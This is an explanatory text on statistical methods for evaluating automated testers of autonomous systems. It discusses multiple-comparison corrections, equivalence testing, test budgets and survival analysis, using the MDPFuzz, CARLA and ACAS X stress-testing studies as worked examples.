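N is the total number of results. With three groups of 20, the denominator is 5.5, so two average ranks must be at least 10.8 apart for a p-value below 0.05. Combining this test with Friedman's is inconsistent, because Friedman's treats the runs as matched and this one treats them as independent. The large differences in the replication would remain significant under either assumption.

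### Correcting for nine comparisons

Each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. If no tester is really better, three independent tests at the 0.05 level produce at least one false positive 14 percent of the time, and nine do so 37 percent of the time.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, m. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by m, the next by m − 1 and so on. Both keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5 percent, but Holm's misses fewer real differences. The more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg correction multiplies each p-value by m and divides it by its rank, counting from the smallest. This limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

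Giamattei and colleagues also trained DQNs to make TransFuser leave its lane or hit a pedestrian, which makes nine comparisons with random search. The corrected values below are calculated from the published p-values, with the usual adjustment that keeps them in order:

| Goal and road | DQN compared with random | Published p | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, left turn | worse | 0.0018 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
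| Vehicle, right turn | better | 0.0029 | 0.023 | 0.010 |
| Vehicle, straight | better | 0.0040 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| Pedestrian, straight | worse | 0.0046 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| Pedestrian, right turn | worse | 0.022 | 0.11 | 0.039 |
| Pedestrian, left turn | better | 0.0505 | 0.20 | 0.076 |
| Lane, right turn | better | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Lane, straight | better | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Lane, left turn | about equal | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

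Four results remain significant after Holm's correction, two favoring the DQN and two favoring random search. The vehicle p-values probably already include a correction for three pairs, so the table's correction is slightly too strict for them.

The lane results rest on very few events. On the right turn, the DQN succeeded in 2 of 20 runs and random search in none. A test for matched pairs gives the published p-value of 0.16. Fisher's exact test, which suits unmatched runs, gives 0.49.

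### Reporting a result that changes direction

In the replication, the DQN caused more vehicle collisions than random search on two of three roads and fewer on the third. This supports a narrower claim than the statement in the abstract that the new agent "outperforms random search." For a claim about roads in general, the unit of analysis is the road, so the sample size is three. Even if the three roads were a random sample, a 95 percent confidence interval for the share of roads on which the DQN does better would run from 9 to 99 percent.

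An average over the roads is also hard to interpret, because which tester it favors depends on the measure. The study scored how quickly each tester caused collisions on a scale from 0 to 1. The DQN scored 0.38 on the straight road, 0.32 on the left turn and 0.34 on the right turn, while random search scored 0.19, 0.51 and 0.06. The average favors the DQN, at 0.35 to 0.25. Counting collisions would probably favor random search. The DQN's advantage on the straight road and right turn combined was less than about two collisions per run, and if its count on the left turn was lower in proportion to its score, it caused about four fewer there than random search.

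It is therefore better to report each road separately, with both failure counts and a confidence interval for the difference between them. Readers can then weight the roads according to their needs. A tester that finds a rare collision on the right turn may be more useful than one that repeats a common collision on the left turn.

Giamattei and colleagues suggest that learning helps where random search finds little, and the pedestrian results fit this. The DQN did worse on the straight road and the right turn, where random search with sensors hit pedestrians 3.85 and 3.10 times per run. It seemed to do better on the left turn, where random search hit them only 1.25 times per run. But this explanation came from the same few roads, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

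In *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared two learned testers on six CARLA roads. One tester added its goals into a single reward, and the other kept them separate. Which did better depended more on the combination of requirements than on the road.

### "No significant difference" does not mean "equivalent"

Dunn's test compared MORLOT to random search with sensors and gave p-values of 1.00, 0.86 and 1.00 for the share of requirements violated. It gave 1.00 on every road for how quickly the two testers reached those violations, and the replication paper states that the test "confirms" the two are equivalent.

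A p-value of 1.00 probably results from the correction rather than from perfect agreement. Dinno notes that software caps corrected p-values at 1, so a Bonferroni correction for three pairs turns any original p-value above 0.33 into 1.00.

With 20 runs per tester, a two-sided Mann-Whitney test is nonsignificant for any observed Â12 from about 0.32 to 0.68. A tester could therefore win or lose two-thirds of the pairs against random and still count as "not significantly different" from it. Dolado, Otero and Harman (2013), in *Equivalence hypothesis testing in experimental software engineering*, note that ordinary significance tests are designed to detect differences, and they recommend a separate method for showing equivalence.

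Equivalence testing starts with a margin, Δ, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least that large in one direction or the other. Researchers then run two one-sided t-tests, where SE is the standard error of the difference:

t_L = (difference + Δ)/SE

t_U = (difference − Δ)/SE

If t_L is significantly above zero and t_U is significantly below zero, the testers are equivalent within the margin. At the 0.05 level, this is the same as checking that a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −Δ and Δ.

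A test can also fail to show either a difference or equivalence. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of two groups of 15 people whose average moods differ by 0.32 points, with an equivalence margin of 0.5. The data are inconclusive because they are consistent both with no difference and with one larger than 0.5. With 200 people per group and the same averages, the difference is statistically significant, but a difference larger than 0.5 can be ruled out, so the groups also count as equivalent.

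The replication published enough numbers to try this on MORLOT. It scored how quickly each tester violated the requirements, again on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Road | MORLOT | Random, sensors | Difference | 90 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.52 | 0.57 | −0.05 | −0.16 to 0.06 |
| Left turn | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.03 | −0.09 to 0.03 |
| Right turn | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.04 | −0.06 to 0.14 |

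When measured by distances, random search scored only 0.23, 0.30 and 0.19, which gave MORLOT an apparent lead of 0.29 to 0.41. If the equivalence margin is half of the smallest lead, about 0.15, MORLOT and random search are equivalent on both turns but not on the straight road, where MORLOT could be as much as 0.16 worse. No interval reaches 0.15 in MORLOT's favor, so the data rule out a lead of that size on any of the three roads. This margin is only an illustration, since researchers have to choose theirs before they see the results.

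Showing equivalence within a narrow margin takes many runs. If two testers are truly equal and each has standard deviation s, the number of runs per tester for 80 percent power is roughly:

n ≈ 17.1 × s²/Δ²

With a standard deviation of 0.2, which is typical of these scores, a margin of 0.1 requires about 69 runs per tester on each road. Showing that Â12 lies between 0.44 and 0.56, so that any advantage is smaller than the conventional "small" effect, would take about 400 runs. At four hours per run, those would take 1,600 hours of simulation for one tester on one road, whereas the whole replication of MORLOT took 720 hours.

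## MDPFuzz and its successors: test budgets, few runs and several environments

MORLOT's lead over random search came from a measurement error. In *MDPFuzz* (2021), Pang, Yuan and Wang introduced a tester but did not compare it with random testing. MDPFuzz adapts fuzzing to systems that make a series of decisions, such as driving policies and walking robots. Fuzzing is a software testing method that runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to find crashes.

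MDPFuzz alters only the starting state of an episode, for example the positions of 100 cars in CARLA, and then lets the simulation run undisturbed. It fills a pool with starting states by sampling at random for two hours, then repeats these steps for 12 hours:

- It picks a state from the pool, favoring states with high sensitivity. Sensitivity is the change in the system's total reward after a small random change to the starting state, divided by the size of that change.
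- It alters the chosen state slightly and runs an episode from it.
- If the system under test fails, it records the altered state as a failure.
- If the system does not fail, it adds the altered state to the pool when the system earned less reward than from the original state, or when the episode was unlike earlier ones.

A learned density model decides what counts as unlike. For an episode with states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, it calculates:

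density = p(s₀) × Π p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁)/p(sₜ)

MDPFuzz fits two Gaussian mixtures (sums of bell curves), one to single states and one to pairs of successive states. Dividing the density of a pair by the density of its first state gives a measure of how likely the next state is, given the current one. A low density for a whole episode means that the episode went somewhere new. MDPFuzz then updates the mixtures, so similar episodes no longer count as new.

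### The original comparison

Pang and colleagues ran MDPFuzz three times on each of five systems and found an average of 81 to 162 failures per system. They compared it only with a version that lacked the density model and kept states only when the reward fell. The full version found more failures, but the published curves show only the median of the three runs. Three runs per version are also too few for a Mann-Whitney test to give a p-value below 0.05.

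The paper's two hours of random sampling provide an accidental baseline. One of the CARLA driving policies failed once in that time, a rate of about 6 failures in 12 hours, whereas MDPFuzz found 162. The published algorithm runs up to three episodes per sampled state, two of them to measure sensitivity, so a purely random tester, which needs only one, might have found 18. Because this estimate is based on a single failure, its upper 95 percent limit is about 100. MDPFuzz therefore probably beat random sampling on this policy, at least in the number of failures.

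### The replication

In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) first ran the original code and found several bugs. In a navigation game, the pool stored references to starting states instead of copies. Each stored state changed as its episode ran, so later tests began where earlier ones had ended. The code also calculated altered states for the sensitivity measure but never used them. For BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot on rough ground, about 20 percent of the alterations changed nothing.

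After fixing the bugs, the researchers ran MDPFuzz with and without its density model three times on four tasks. It found more failures without the density model on three of them. When they left the bugs in for the navigation game, the full version found more failures, as it had in Pang and colleagues' experiments, so those experiments probably had the bugs too.

The researchers then rewrote MDPFuzz from its published description, added three tasks and included a random baseline. Each tester ran 5,000 one-episode tests per run, with five runs per task (three on CARLA). Both versions of MDPFuzz beat random testing on six of the seven tasks. On the seventh, Lunar Lander, all three testers found about the same number of failures. The Lunar Lander policy fails from only about 0.5 percent of starting states, so 5,000 random tests should produce around 25 failures.

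The density model did not help MDPFuzz find more failures. Without it, MDPFuzz found 175 percent more failures on an aircraft task, 33 percent more on CARLA and at least as many in the other environments. Trying 20 other combinations of the density model's settings did not change this.

Mazouni and colleagues report medians and interquartile ranges without a significance test. The six wins over random testing are still some evidence of a difference, since if two testers were equally good, one of them would win all six tasks only 3 percent of the time. The effect of the density model on CARLA is less certain. The full version found more failures in 24 hours with the original code, but fewer in 5,000 tests with the rewritten code. Both results come from three runs per tester.

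### Removing a component

A random baseline shows whether a tester is worth using. Removing a component shows whether that component is worth having when the rest of the tester is already there. The two comparisons add up:

full − random = (full − reduced) + (reduced − random)

Suppose random testing finds 100 failures, a full tester finds 80, and the same tester without one of its components finds 60. Adding the component increases the number of failures found by a third, so a paper that reported only this comparison would make the full tester look successful, although random testing finds more failures than either version. For MDPFuzz, by contrast, the reduced version beat random testing on most tasks, and adding the density model gave no further gain.

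Removing a component also makes a tester faster. In the replication of the original code, the reduced version needed less than 6 hours to run as many tests as the full version ran in 12, except on CARLA, where it needed 16 hours to match the full version's 24. A comparison over equal time therefore reflects both how much the component helps and how much it slows the tester. The original code for BipedalWalker contained a baseline that calculated the densities and then ignored them, which shows whether the densities contain useful information but not how much time they take to calculate. The density model also failed to help when each version ran 5,000 tests, so its running time was not the only problem.

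Another option is to replace only the learned part with random choices. *SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) did this with DARWIN, a software fuzzer that uses an evolutionary method to decide how to alter its inputs. The random version covered about as much of the tested programs' code as the original, with no statistically significant difference. DARWIN still ranked above two older fuzzers in the same tests, so its advantage over them may have come from something other than evolution.

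### Equal time or equal tests

Several researchers have built on MDPFuzz. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) compared five such testers with random testing in three environments, BipedalWalker, CARLA and MountainCar, the last of which has an underpowered car swing back and forth to get up a hill. Each tester had five 12-hour runs with different random seeds.

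Their updated version of MDPFuzz takes the replication into account. CureFuzz, from *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025), replaces the density model with a curiosity score, which is high when one neural network fails to predict another's output. SeqDivFuzz cuts episodes short if they resemble earlier ones, G-Model generates starting states with a diffusion model, and QDFuzz searches for failures that differ from each other.

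On MountainCar, the agent crashed in 1.21 percent of CureFuzz's tests, compared with 0.91 percent of random tests. Random testing still found more unique crashes per run, 5,731 compared with CureFuzz's 1,045, because it ran seven times as many tests. The last column below shows how many crashes each tester would find in 80,000 tests at its average rate.

| Tester | Tests in 12 hours | Crashes per 100 tests | Crashes found | Crashes per 80,000 tests |
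|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 446,376 | 1.31 | 5,861 | 1,050 |
| Random | 626,885 | 0.91 | 5,731 | 731 |
| QDFuzz | 453,012 | 1.20 | 5,455 | 963 |
| G-Model | 247,001 | 0.49 | 1,210 | 392 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 86,868 | 1.21 | 1,048 | 965 |
| CureFuzz | 86,480 | 1.21 | 1,045 | 967 |

With equal time, random testing comes second and CureFuzz last. With equal tests, CureFuzz comes second and random testing fifth.

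A guided tester finds more failures than a random one in the same time only if its higher failure rate makes up for its lower speed. On BipedalWalker, QDFuzz crashed the robot in 5.56 percent of tests and random testing in 1.81 percent, so QDFuzz had to run at least 33 percent as many tests as random testing to find as many crashes. It ran 30 percent as many and found 7,330 crashes, compared with 8,026 for random testing, so a slightly faster implementation of QDFuzz would have found more crashes than random testing.

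A tester's speed matters much less when the simulation is slow. Random testing took about 0.07 seconds per test on MountainCar and 18 seconds on CARLA. The testers' own calculations add little to those 18 seconds, and all six averaged between 1,900 and 2,400 tests on CARLA. Failures per test is therefore the more useful measure for an engineer with a slow simulator or a real robot, even if the published ranking uses hours.

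### A tester that stops early

Kang and colleagues note that CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz ran out of starting states within four hours on MountainCar and eight on BipedalWalker, so CureFuzz was not necessarily slow. On BipedalWalker, the researchers supplied 1,000 starting states, and CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes in each of the five runs. It probably drops a starting state after one crash, in which case the crash count only reflects how many starting states it was given.

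The researchers also report the area under each tester's curve of crashes over time, which is larger when crashes are found earlier. Random testing on MountainCar scored 35,330 crash-hours, close to the 34,386 it would have scored by finding 5,731 crashes at a steady rate over 12 hours. CureFuzz scored 943. If it had found all its 1,045 crashes within four hours, the remaining eight hours alone should have added 8,360. The calculation apparently ended when CureFuzz stopped, which lowered its score for finishing early.

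If CureFuzz found crashes at a steady rate, an area of 943 means it stopped after about 1.8 hours. At that pace it would have found almost 7,000 crashes in 12 hours, more than random testing. The estimate would be lower if most of its crashes came late in the run. Still, a user could have restarted CureFuzz with new starting states, and the benchmark doesn't show how well that would have worked.

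### Budgets in software fuzzing

The length of a run can also change the ranking. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) compared the fuzzer AFL with an improved version, AFLFast, usually in 30 runs of 24 hours. On one program, the median number of crashes found after six hours was 4 for AFLFast and 0 for AFL. After 24 hours, it was 8 for AFLFast and 14 for AFL. Both differences were highly significant, so a study that stopped after six hours would have reached the wrong conclusion about a full day of testing.

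The starting input mattered even more. Klees and colleagues also ran AFL without its coverage feedback, so that it altered inputs without learning from the results, much like a random baseline. On a video program, this version found no crashes from an empty file, while normal AFL found a median of 382.5. From one valid video, the version without feedback found 5,000 and normal AFL found 102. Whether feedback helped therefore depended on the starting input, which many papers do not document.

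Schloegel and colleagues found that 8 of 150 fuzzing papers divided computing resources unequally. Four of these didn't count the new method's preprocessing time, and one gave every tester the same number of tests, which favored slow testers. Schloegel and colleagues also reran EcoFuzz, whose designers had plotted the paths it found against the number of tests. In nearly every comparison, it covered less code over time than the other testers.

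Plotting failures against both hours and the number of tests can avoid most of these problems. Hours depend on the computer and the quality of the code, while the number of tests leaves out the computation used to choose them. The test count should also include any extra episodes run to guide the search, such as MDPFuzz's sensitivity checks.

### Five runs per environment

Kang and colleagues conclude that MDPFuzz outperforms every other tester. Their published averages and spreads allow a Welch's t-test against random testing in each environment:

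| Environment | MDPFuzz crashes (standard deviation) | Random crashes (standard deviation) | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 5,861 (105) | 5,731 (155) | 2 percent | 0.16 |
| BipedalWalker | 11,945 (1,087) | 8,026 (72) | 49 percent | 0.001 |
| CARLA | 291 (160) | 157 (7) | 85 percent | 0.13 |

Only the BipedalWalker result is clear. CARLA has the largest relative difference, but MDPFuzz's standard deviation there is 55.1 percent of its average, compared with 4.5 percent for random testing. The standard error of the difference is √((160² + 7²)/5), or 72 crashes, which gives a t-value of about 1.9. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 65 fewer crashes with MDPFuzz than with random testing to 333 more.

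A rank test might give a different result. Four MDPFuzz runs with about 219 crashes each and one with about 578 would match the published average and standard deviation. All five would then find more crashes than random testing, and the exact Mann-Whitney p-value would be 0.0079. Readers would need the five individual results to know whether this happened.

The number of tests per run also looks odd. MDPFuzz averaged 1,909 tests on CARLA, with a standard deviation of 33 percent of the mean, compared with less than 4 percent for the other testers. Four runs of about 2,190 tests and one that stopped after about 780 would produce these figures. If a simulator failure ended one run early, the average of 291 crashes understates how many MDPFuzz can find in 12 hours.

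G-Model found only 188 crashes on CARLA, but with a standard deviation of 18, so the evidence that it beats random testing (p = 0.014) is stronger than the evidence for MDPFuzz. Even this result would not remain significant after a Holm correction for the five comparisons with random testing, which raises the p-value to 0.07.

Researchers would need about a dozen runs per tester to detect a difference as large as the one measured for MDPFuzz on CARLA, assuming the same spreads. Studies of software fuzzing disagree about how many runs are enough. In *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same fuzzer on a PDF program 20 times, for 23 hours each, and found from 1 to 13 distinct bug signatures per run. They recommend more than 20 runs of over 12 hours each. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes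 via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) reports that cutting the runs from 20 to 5 did not change its conclusions about the fuzzers.

Both can be right, since five runs are plenty to detect a gap like the one on BipedalWalker but too few for CARLA. Few papers check whether they have enough runs for the gap they report. Of the 150 papers that Schloegel and colleagues reviewed, 55 percent used fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment, and 63 percent used no statistical test.

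### Pooling the environments

Kang and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is for paired results. It ranks the differences within pairs by size, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. If the testers are equally good, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative.

Five pairs have 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of signs. All the differences have the same sign in only two of these, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. No single environment can give a significant result, however large the gap. The normal approximation would give 0.043 for five wins out of five, which is too low. An exact Mann-Whitney test on the same ten results can give a p-value as low as 0.0079, and it is more suitable if the runs in each pair share only a seed number.

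The published table nevertheless places MDPFuzz alone in the top group for unique crashes, with one grade covering all three environments. The researchers don't explain how they combined the environments, but they probably pooled the runs into 15 pairs, for which the smallest possible p-value is 0.00006.

Pooling raw crash counts gives the most weight to the environment with the most crashes. Suppose a tester beats random testing by thousands of crashes in each BipedalWalker run and by hundreds in each MountainCar run, but loses every CARLA run by a few dozen:

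| Environment | Result in all five runs | Ranks | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker | wins by thousands | 11 to 15 | 65 |
| MountainCar | wins by hundreds | 6 to 10 | 40 |
| CARLA | loses by dozens | 1 to 5 | 15 |

The positive ranks add up to 105 and the negative ranks to 15, which gives a p-value of 0.008. The rank-biserial correlation, which Kang and colleagues used as the effect size and count as large from 0.5, is (105 − 15)/120, or 0.75. The tester would thus appear clearly better overall, even though it lost every run in the most realistic environment.

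Ranking the results within each environment before combining them removes differences in scale. The van Elteren test does this by adding weighted Mann-Whitney statistics, but it supports a claim about these three environments only. For a claim about environments in general, the sample size is three, and three wins out of three give a two-sided p-value of 0.25. Mazouni and colleagues' seven tasks are a better basis for a general claim, although they also chose their tasks by hand.

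### What counts as one failure

Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if either the starting state or the path to the crash differs. Because positions and speeds are continuous, almost any two crashes are different. Random testing found unique crashes in 0.91, 1.81 and 6.61 percent of tests in the three environments. In 1,000 separate random tests, the same agents failed 1.1, 1.6 and 7.2 percent of the time. These rates agree within sampling error, so requiring crashes to be unique excluded hardly any crashes.

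In ordinary software, researchers can check how many bugs caused the crashes. Klees and colleagues ran about 57,000 crashing inputs that AFL and AFLFast had labeled unique on 812 successive versions of the program. They assigned an input to a bug if fixing that bug stopped the input from crashing the program. Nearly all the inputs came from nine bugs. AFLFast had found significantly more unique crashes than AFL (p = 10⁻¹⁰), but the difference in the number of bugs was small and not significant (p = 0.066). In tests by Schloegel and colleagues, the fuzzer MemLock produced far more unique crashes than AFL on three programs but found three bugs, while AFL found four.

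Benchmarks such as *Magma* (2020) avoid the problem by using programs with known bugs. A trained agent has no list of bugs, so Kang and colleagues grouped similar crashes with a clustering algorithm and counted the groups. On CARLA, the crashes formed on average 2.0 groups of behavior for MDPFuzz, 6.2 for random testing and 10.4 for G-Model. By this measure, random testing found more kinds of crash than MDPFuzz, with about half as many crashes. Mazouni and colleagues saw a similar pattern on CARLA, where random testing's failures were widely scattered and MDPFuzz's were concentrated in a few clusters.

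But the number of groups is a rough measure. When Kang and colleagues grouped the starting states instead, random testing scored 2.0 in every environment, which is probably the lowest score the method can give. Random starting states cover the whole space, but evenly spread points don't form many groups. A tester that concentrated on eight small regions would score higher but explore less of the space.

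Some failures shouldn't count, because no agent could have avoided them. In CARLA, Pang and colleagues addressed this by starting the tested car from a standstill, so it could always avoid a crash by staying put. Kang and colleagues instead count a crash only if a second, independently trained agent completes the task from the same starting state. This excludes impossible situations, but also difficult ones that both agents fail. They also count it as a crash if the car doesn't reach its destination in time, so a car that stays put now fails. The 162 failures in the original study and the 291 in the benchmark are therefore based on different definitions of failure.

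Crashes are most useful if they help engineers improve the system. Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker agent separately on each tester's crashes, then tested each retrained agent with all six testers. SeqDivFuzz had found by far the fewest crashes, 97 per run in the main comparison. But only the agent retrained on its crashes failed less often against every tester, by between 2 and 80 percent. Retraining on CureFuzz's crashes made the agent fail 48 percent more often under random testing.

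This evidence is weak, because the researchers report one result per combination and no variation between retrained agents. The starting figures are also puzzling, because random testing found 4,399 crashes before retraining but 8,026 in the main comparison, where the standard deviation was less than 1 percent. Repeating the retraining with several seeds would show whether SeqDivFuzz's few crashes are more useful than MDPFuzz's thousands.

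## Aircraft collision avoidance: rare failures and runs that find none

In Kang and colleagues' benchmark, random testing found failures in every environment. But in a system that rarely fails, such as ACAS X, it may find none, leaving no failure counts to compare. ACAS X warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it to replace TCAS, the system airliners have carried since the 1990s.

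*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) tested prototypes of ACAS X with a learned search for the most likely way the system can fail. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

### How the search works

Each simulated encounter starts with two aircraft whose positions and speeds come from a statistical model of US radar data. Both carry ACAS X, and their pilots follow its instructions after a five-second delay. Until then, the pilots turn, climb and change speed at random, according to the radar model. The simulation advances one second at a time for up to 50 steps.

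The testing agent influences these maneuvers by choosing the seed of the random number generator for each second. The random baseline, direct Monte Carlo simulation, picks every seed at random. Both can therefore take the same actions, and neither can make a pilot do something that is impossible under the radar model.

The agent's reward has three parts:

- For every second of flight, it receives the logarithm of the probability density of the pilots' maneuvers, which is higher for more likely maneuvers.
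- If the encounter ends without a near-collision, it loses the distance between the aircraft at their closest point.
- If a near-collision occurs, it receives a fixed reward of zero or more instead of this penalty.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among all the paths to a near-collision, the most likely one earns the most.

The agent learns by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the seed sequences it has tried. At each point in the tree, it either adds a new seed or picks the existing one with the highest value of:

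Q + c√(ln N/n)

Q is the average total reward after choosing that seed, N is the number of visits to this point and n is the number of times the agent has tried the seed. The second term favors seeds the agent has rarely tried, and the constant c, here 100, sets how strong this preference is. Beyond the edge of the tree, the search picks seeds at random until the encounter ends, then updates Q along the path it took.

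The search ran 2,000 simulations from the same starting position, then returned the best path it had found. It found a near-collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. With three aircraft and 1,000 simulations per encounter, it found a near-collision in 25 of 100 encounters.

### Random simulation found nothing

Lee and colleagues then gave tree search and random simulation equal computing time on a laptop, so that tree search's extra calculations counted against it. Across 100 two-aircraft encounters, tree search found more near-collisions as the time limit rose, while random simulation found none at any of the several limits plotted.

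The error bars show the standard error across the 100 encounters. Lee and colleagues report no repeated searches of the same encounter. This design is reasonable for a claim about the method, because the search learns from scratch each time, so the 100 results include variation from both the encounters and the search. But without repeats, nobody can tell whether the other 82 encounters in the main experiment were safe or the search missed failures by chance. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty.

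The absence of failures in the random simulations is a little surprising. In separate simulations of about 6 million encounters from the same radar model, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision rate of 0.000174, or about 1 in 5,700. At that rate, 2,000 random simulations of each of 100 encounters would produce about 35 near-collisions on average. The time limits may have allowed fewer simulations, and the two sets of simulations may have differed in other ways.

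Another possible explanation is that the risk is concentrated in a few starting positions. If all the risk came from 1 percent of starting positions, a sample of 100 would include none of those positions 37 percent of the time, and random simulation from that sample would find no failures however long it ran. Simulations from the same starting position are not independent tests of the system, just as repeated tests of one trained car are not independent tests of its training method.

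### How long a random search takes

Suppose each random test independently has probability q of causing a failure. The number of tests up to and including the first failure then follows a geometric distribution:

P(first failure on test k) = (1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹ × q

If each test independently has a small probability q of finding a failure, the number of tests until the first failure has a mean of 1/q and a standard deviation almost as large. When q is 0.01, the average is 100 tests, but the middle 95 percent of runs take from 3 to about 370.

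If each independent test has probability q of finding a failure, the chance of finding none in n tests is (1 − q)ⁿ. A run that reaches its budget without a failure is censored, meaning that its time to failure is known only to be longer than the budget. If the budget equals the average time to failure, 37 percent of random runs are censored, and with three times that budget, 5 percent are. At the ACAS X rate, a run of 2,000 independent random encounters would have a 71 percent chance of finding no near-collision.

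A run that finds no failures doesn't show that a system is safe. If a system fails each test with probability q, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. That probability falls to 5 percent when q is about 3/n, so after 1,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent at this threshold. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues that standard evaluations of trained agents create a false sense of safety for this reason.

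The 3/n rule gives a one-sided 95 percent limit. A two-sided interval leaves 2.5 percent at each end, so its limit is about 3.7/n. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, uses the two-sided limit when it notes that a robot with 20 successes in 20 trials may have a true success rate as low as 83.2 percent.

The wait for a first failure varies so much that a single run of each tester is almost worthless as a comparison. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) applied the same kind of search to software that calculates an aircraft's route, running each tester once for 5,000 episodes. The learned search found its first failure in episode 61 and random simulation in episode 128, a gap of 67 episodes. Random simulation found five failures in all, which suggests an average wait of about 1,000 episodes. Two random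 testers with that average wait would find their first failures more than 67 episodes apart over 90 percent of the time.

### The faster tester on average can lose most races

In the earlier example, the guided tester always needs 85 tests to find a failure. Random testing, with a 1 percent chance of finding a failure on each test, needs 100 tests on average but finishes first 57 percent of the time (1 − 0.99⁸⁴).

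The budget complicates the comparison further. The last two columns below count every unfinished run as if it had ended at the budget, which gives the restricted mean:

| Budget (tests) | Random runs that find a failure | Guided runs that find a failure | Restricted mean, random | Restricted mean, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 55 percent | 0 percent | 55 | 80 |
| 100 | 63 percent | 100 percent | 63 | 85 |
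| 200 | 87 percent | 100 percent | 87 | 85 |
| 500 | 99 percent | 100 percent | 99 | 85 |

A researcher who stopped after 80 tests would conclude that the guided tester never finds a failure. With 100 tests, it finds one more reliably than the random tester but still has the worse restricted mean. It leads on both measures only from about 190 tests. The budget similarly affected the results when Klees and colleagues compared fuzzers.

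### Runs that either succeed or fail

If most random runs find nothing, the simplest outcome to compare is the number of runs that find a failure. Suppose a trained tester succeeds in 4 of 10 runs and a random one in 0 of 10. Fisher's exact test fixes the total at four successes and counts the ways they could be distributed among the 20 runs. There are 4,845 ways. In 210 of them the trained tester has all four successes, and in another 210 the random one does. The two-sided p-value is therefore 420/4,845, or 0.09. With 5 successes against 0, it is 504/15,504, or 0.03.

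Ten runs per tester are too few to reliably detect a success rate of this size. If the trained tester's true success rate is 40 percent and the random one's is zero, the test gives a significant result only 37 percent of the time. With 20 runs each, 5 successes against 0 are enough for significance, and the power rises to 95 percent.

With 100 encounters per tester, as in the ACAS X comparison, six successes against none give a p-value of 0.03. If tree search found near-collisions in 18 encounters, as in the main experiment, and the other tester found none, the p-value would be about 0.000003. McNemar's test is more suitable when both testers search the same encounters. It uses only the encounters in which only one tester succeeded, and gives a p-value of about 0.000008 for 18 against none.

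### What to do with the censored runs

Fisher's test counts a failure found after one minute the same as one found just before the budget ran out. To use the times, we need a way to include the runs that found nothing. Suppose two testers each have five runs, with a budget of 100 tests per run. The trained tester finds a failure in every run, after 20, 35, 50, 65 and 90 tests. The random tester finds a failure in two runs, after 15 and 40 tests, and nothing in the other three.

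The restricted mean, which keeps all the runs, is 71 tests for random testing and 52 for the trained tester. Dropping the three random-testing runs that found no failure would leave only the successful ones, which average 27.5 tests, and make random testing look almost twice as fast as the trained tester.

A survival curve shows the share of runs that have not yet found a failure at each point in time. Medical researchers use the same kind of curve to show the share of patients still alive. If all runs have the same budget, this share can be counted directly. If some runs stop early, for example because the simulator crashes, the Kaplan-Meier method counts each run only for as long as it was searching. Every time a run finds a failure, the method multiplies the curve's current value by the share of active runs that did not find one at that moment. *Magma* used this method for fuzzers that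 sometimes failed to find a known bug in ten runs of 24 hours or seven days.

The log-rank test compares two whole curves. Each time a run finds a failure, it calculates the chance that this run would belong to the trained tester if the testers were equally good. This is the trained tester's share of the runs still searching:

| Test number | Tester that finds a failure | Trained runs still searching | Random runs still searching | Expected for trained |
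|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Random | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 20 | Trained | 5 | 4 | 0.56 |
| 35 | Trained | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 40 | Random | 3 | 4 | 0.43 |
| 50 | Trained | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 65 | Trained | 2 | 3 | 0.40 |
| 90 | Trained | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |

The expected values add up to 3.13, but the trained tester found five failures. As *Review of statistical methods for survival analysis using genomic data* explains, the test divides the difference between the observed and expected totals by its standard deviation. When only one run at a time finds a failure, a row with expected value e adds e(1 − e) to the variance. The variance totals 1.67, so the difference is 1.87/√1.67, or 1.44 standard deviations. The p-value is about 0.15, so five runs per tester are again too few to show a difference.

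The same totals also give an effect size. *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* (1977) divides the observed number by the expected number for each group and compares the two ratios. The ratios here are 5/3.13 for the trained tester and 2/3.87 for the random one, so the trained tester finds failures at roughly three times the rate.

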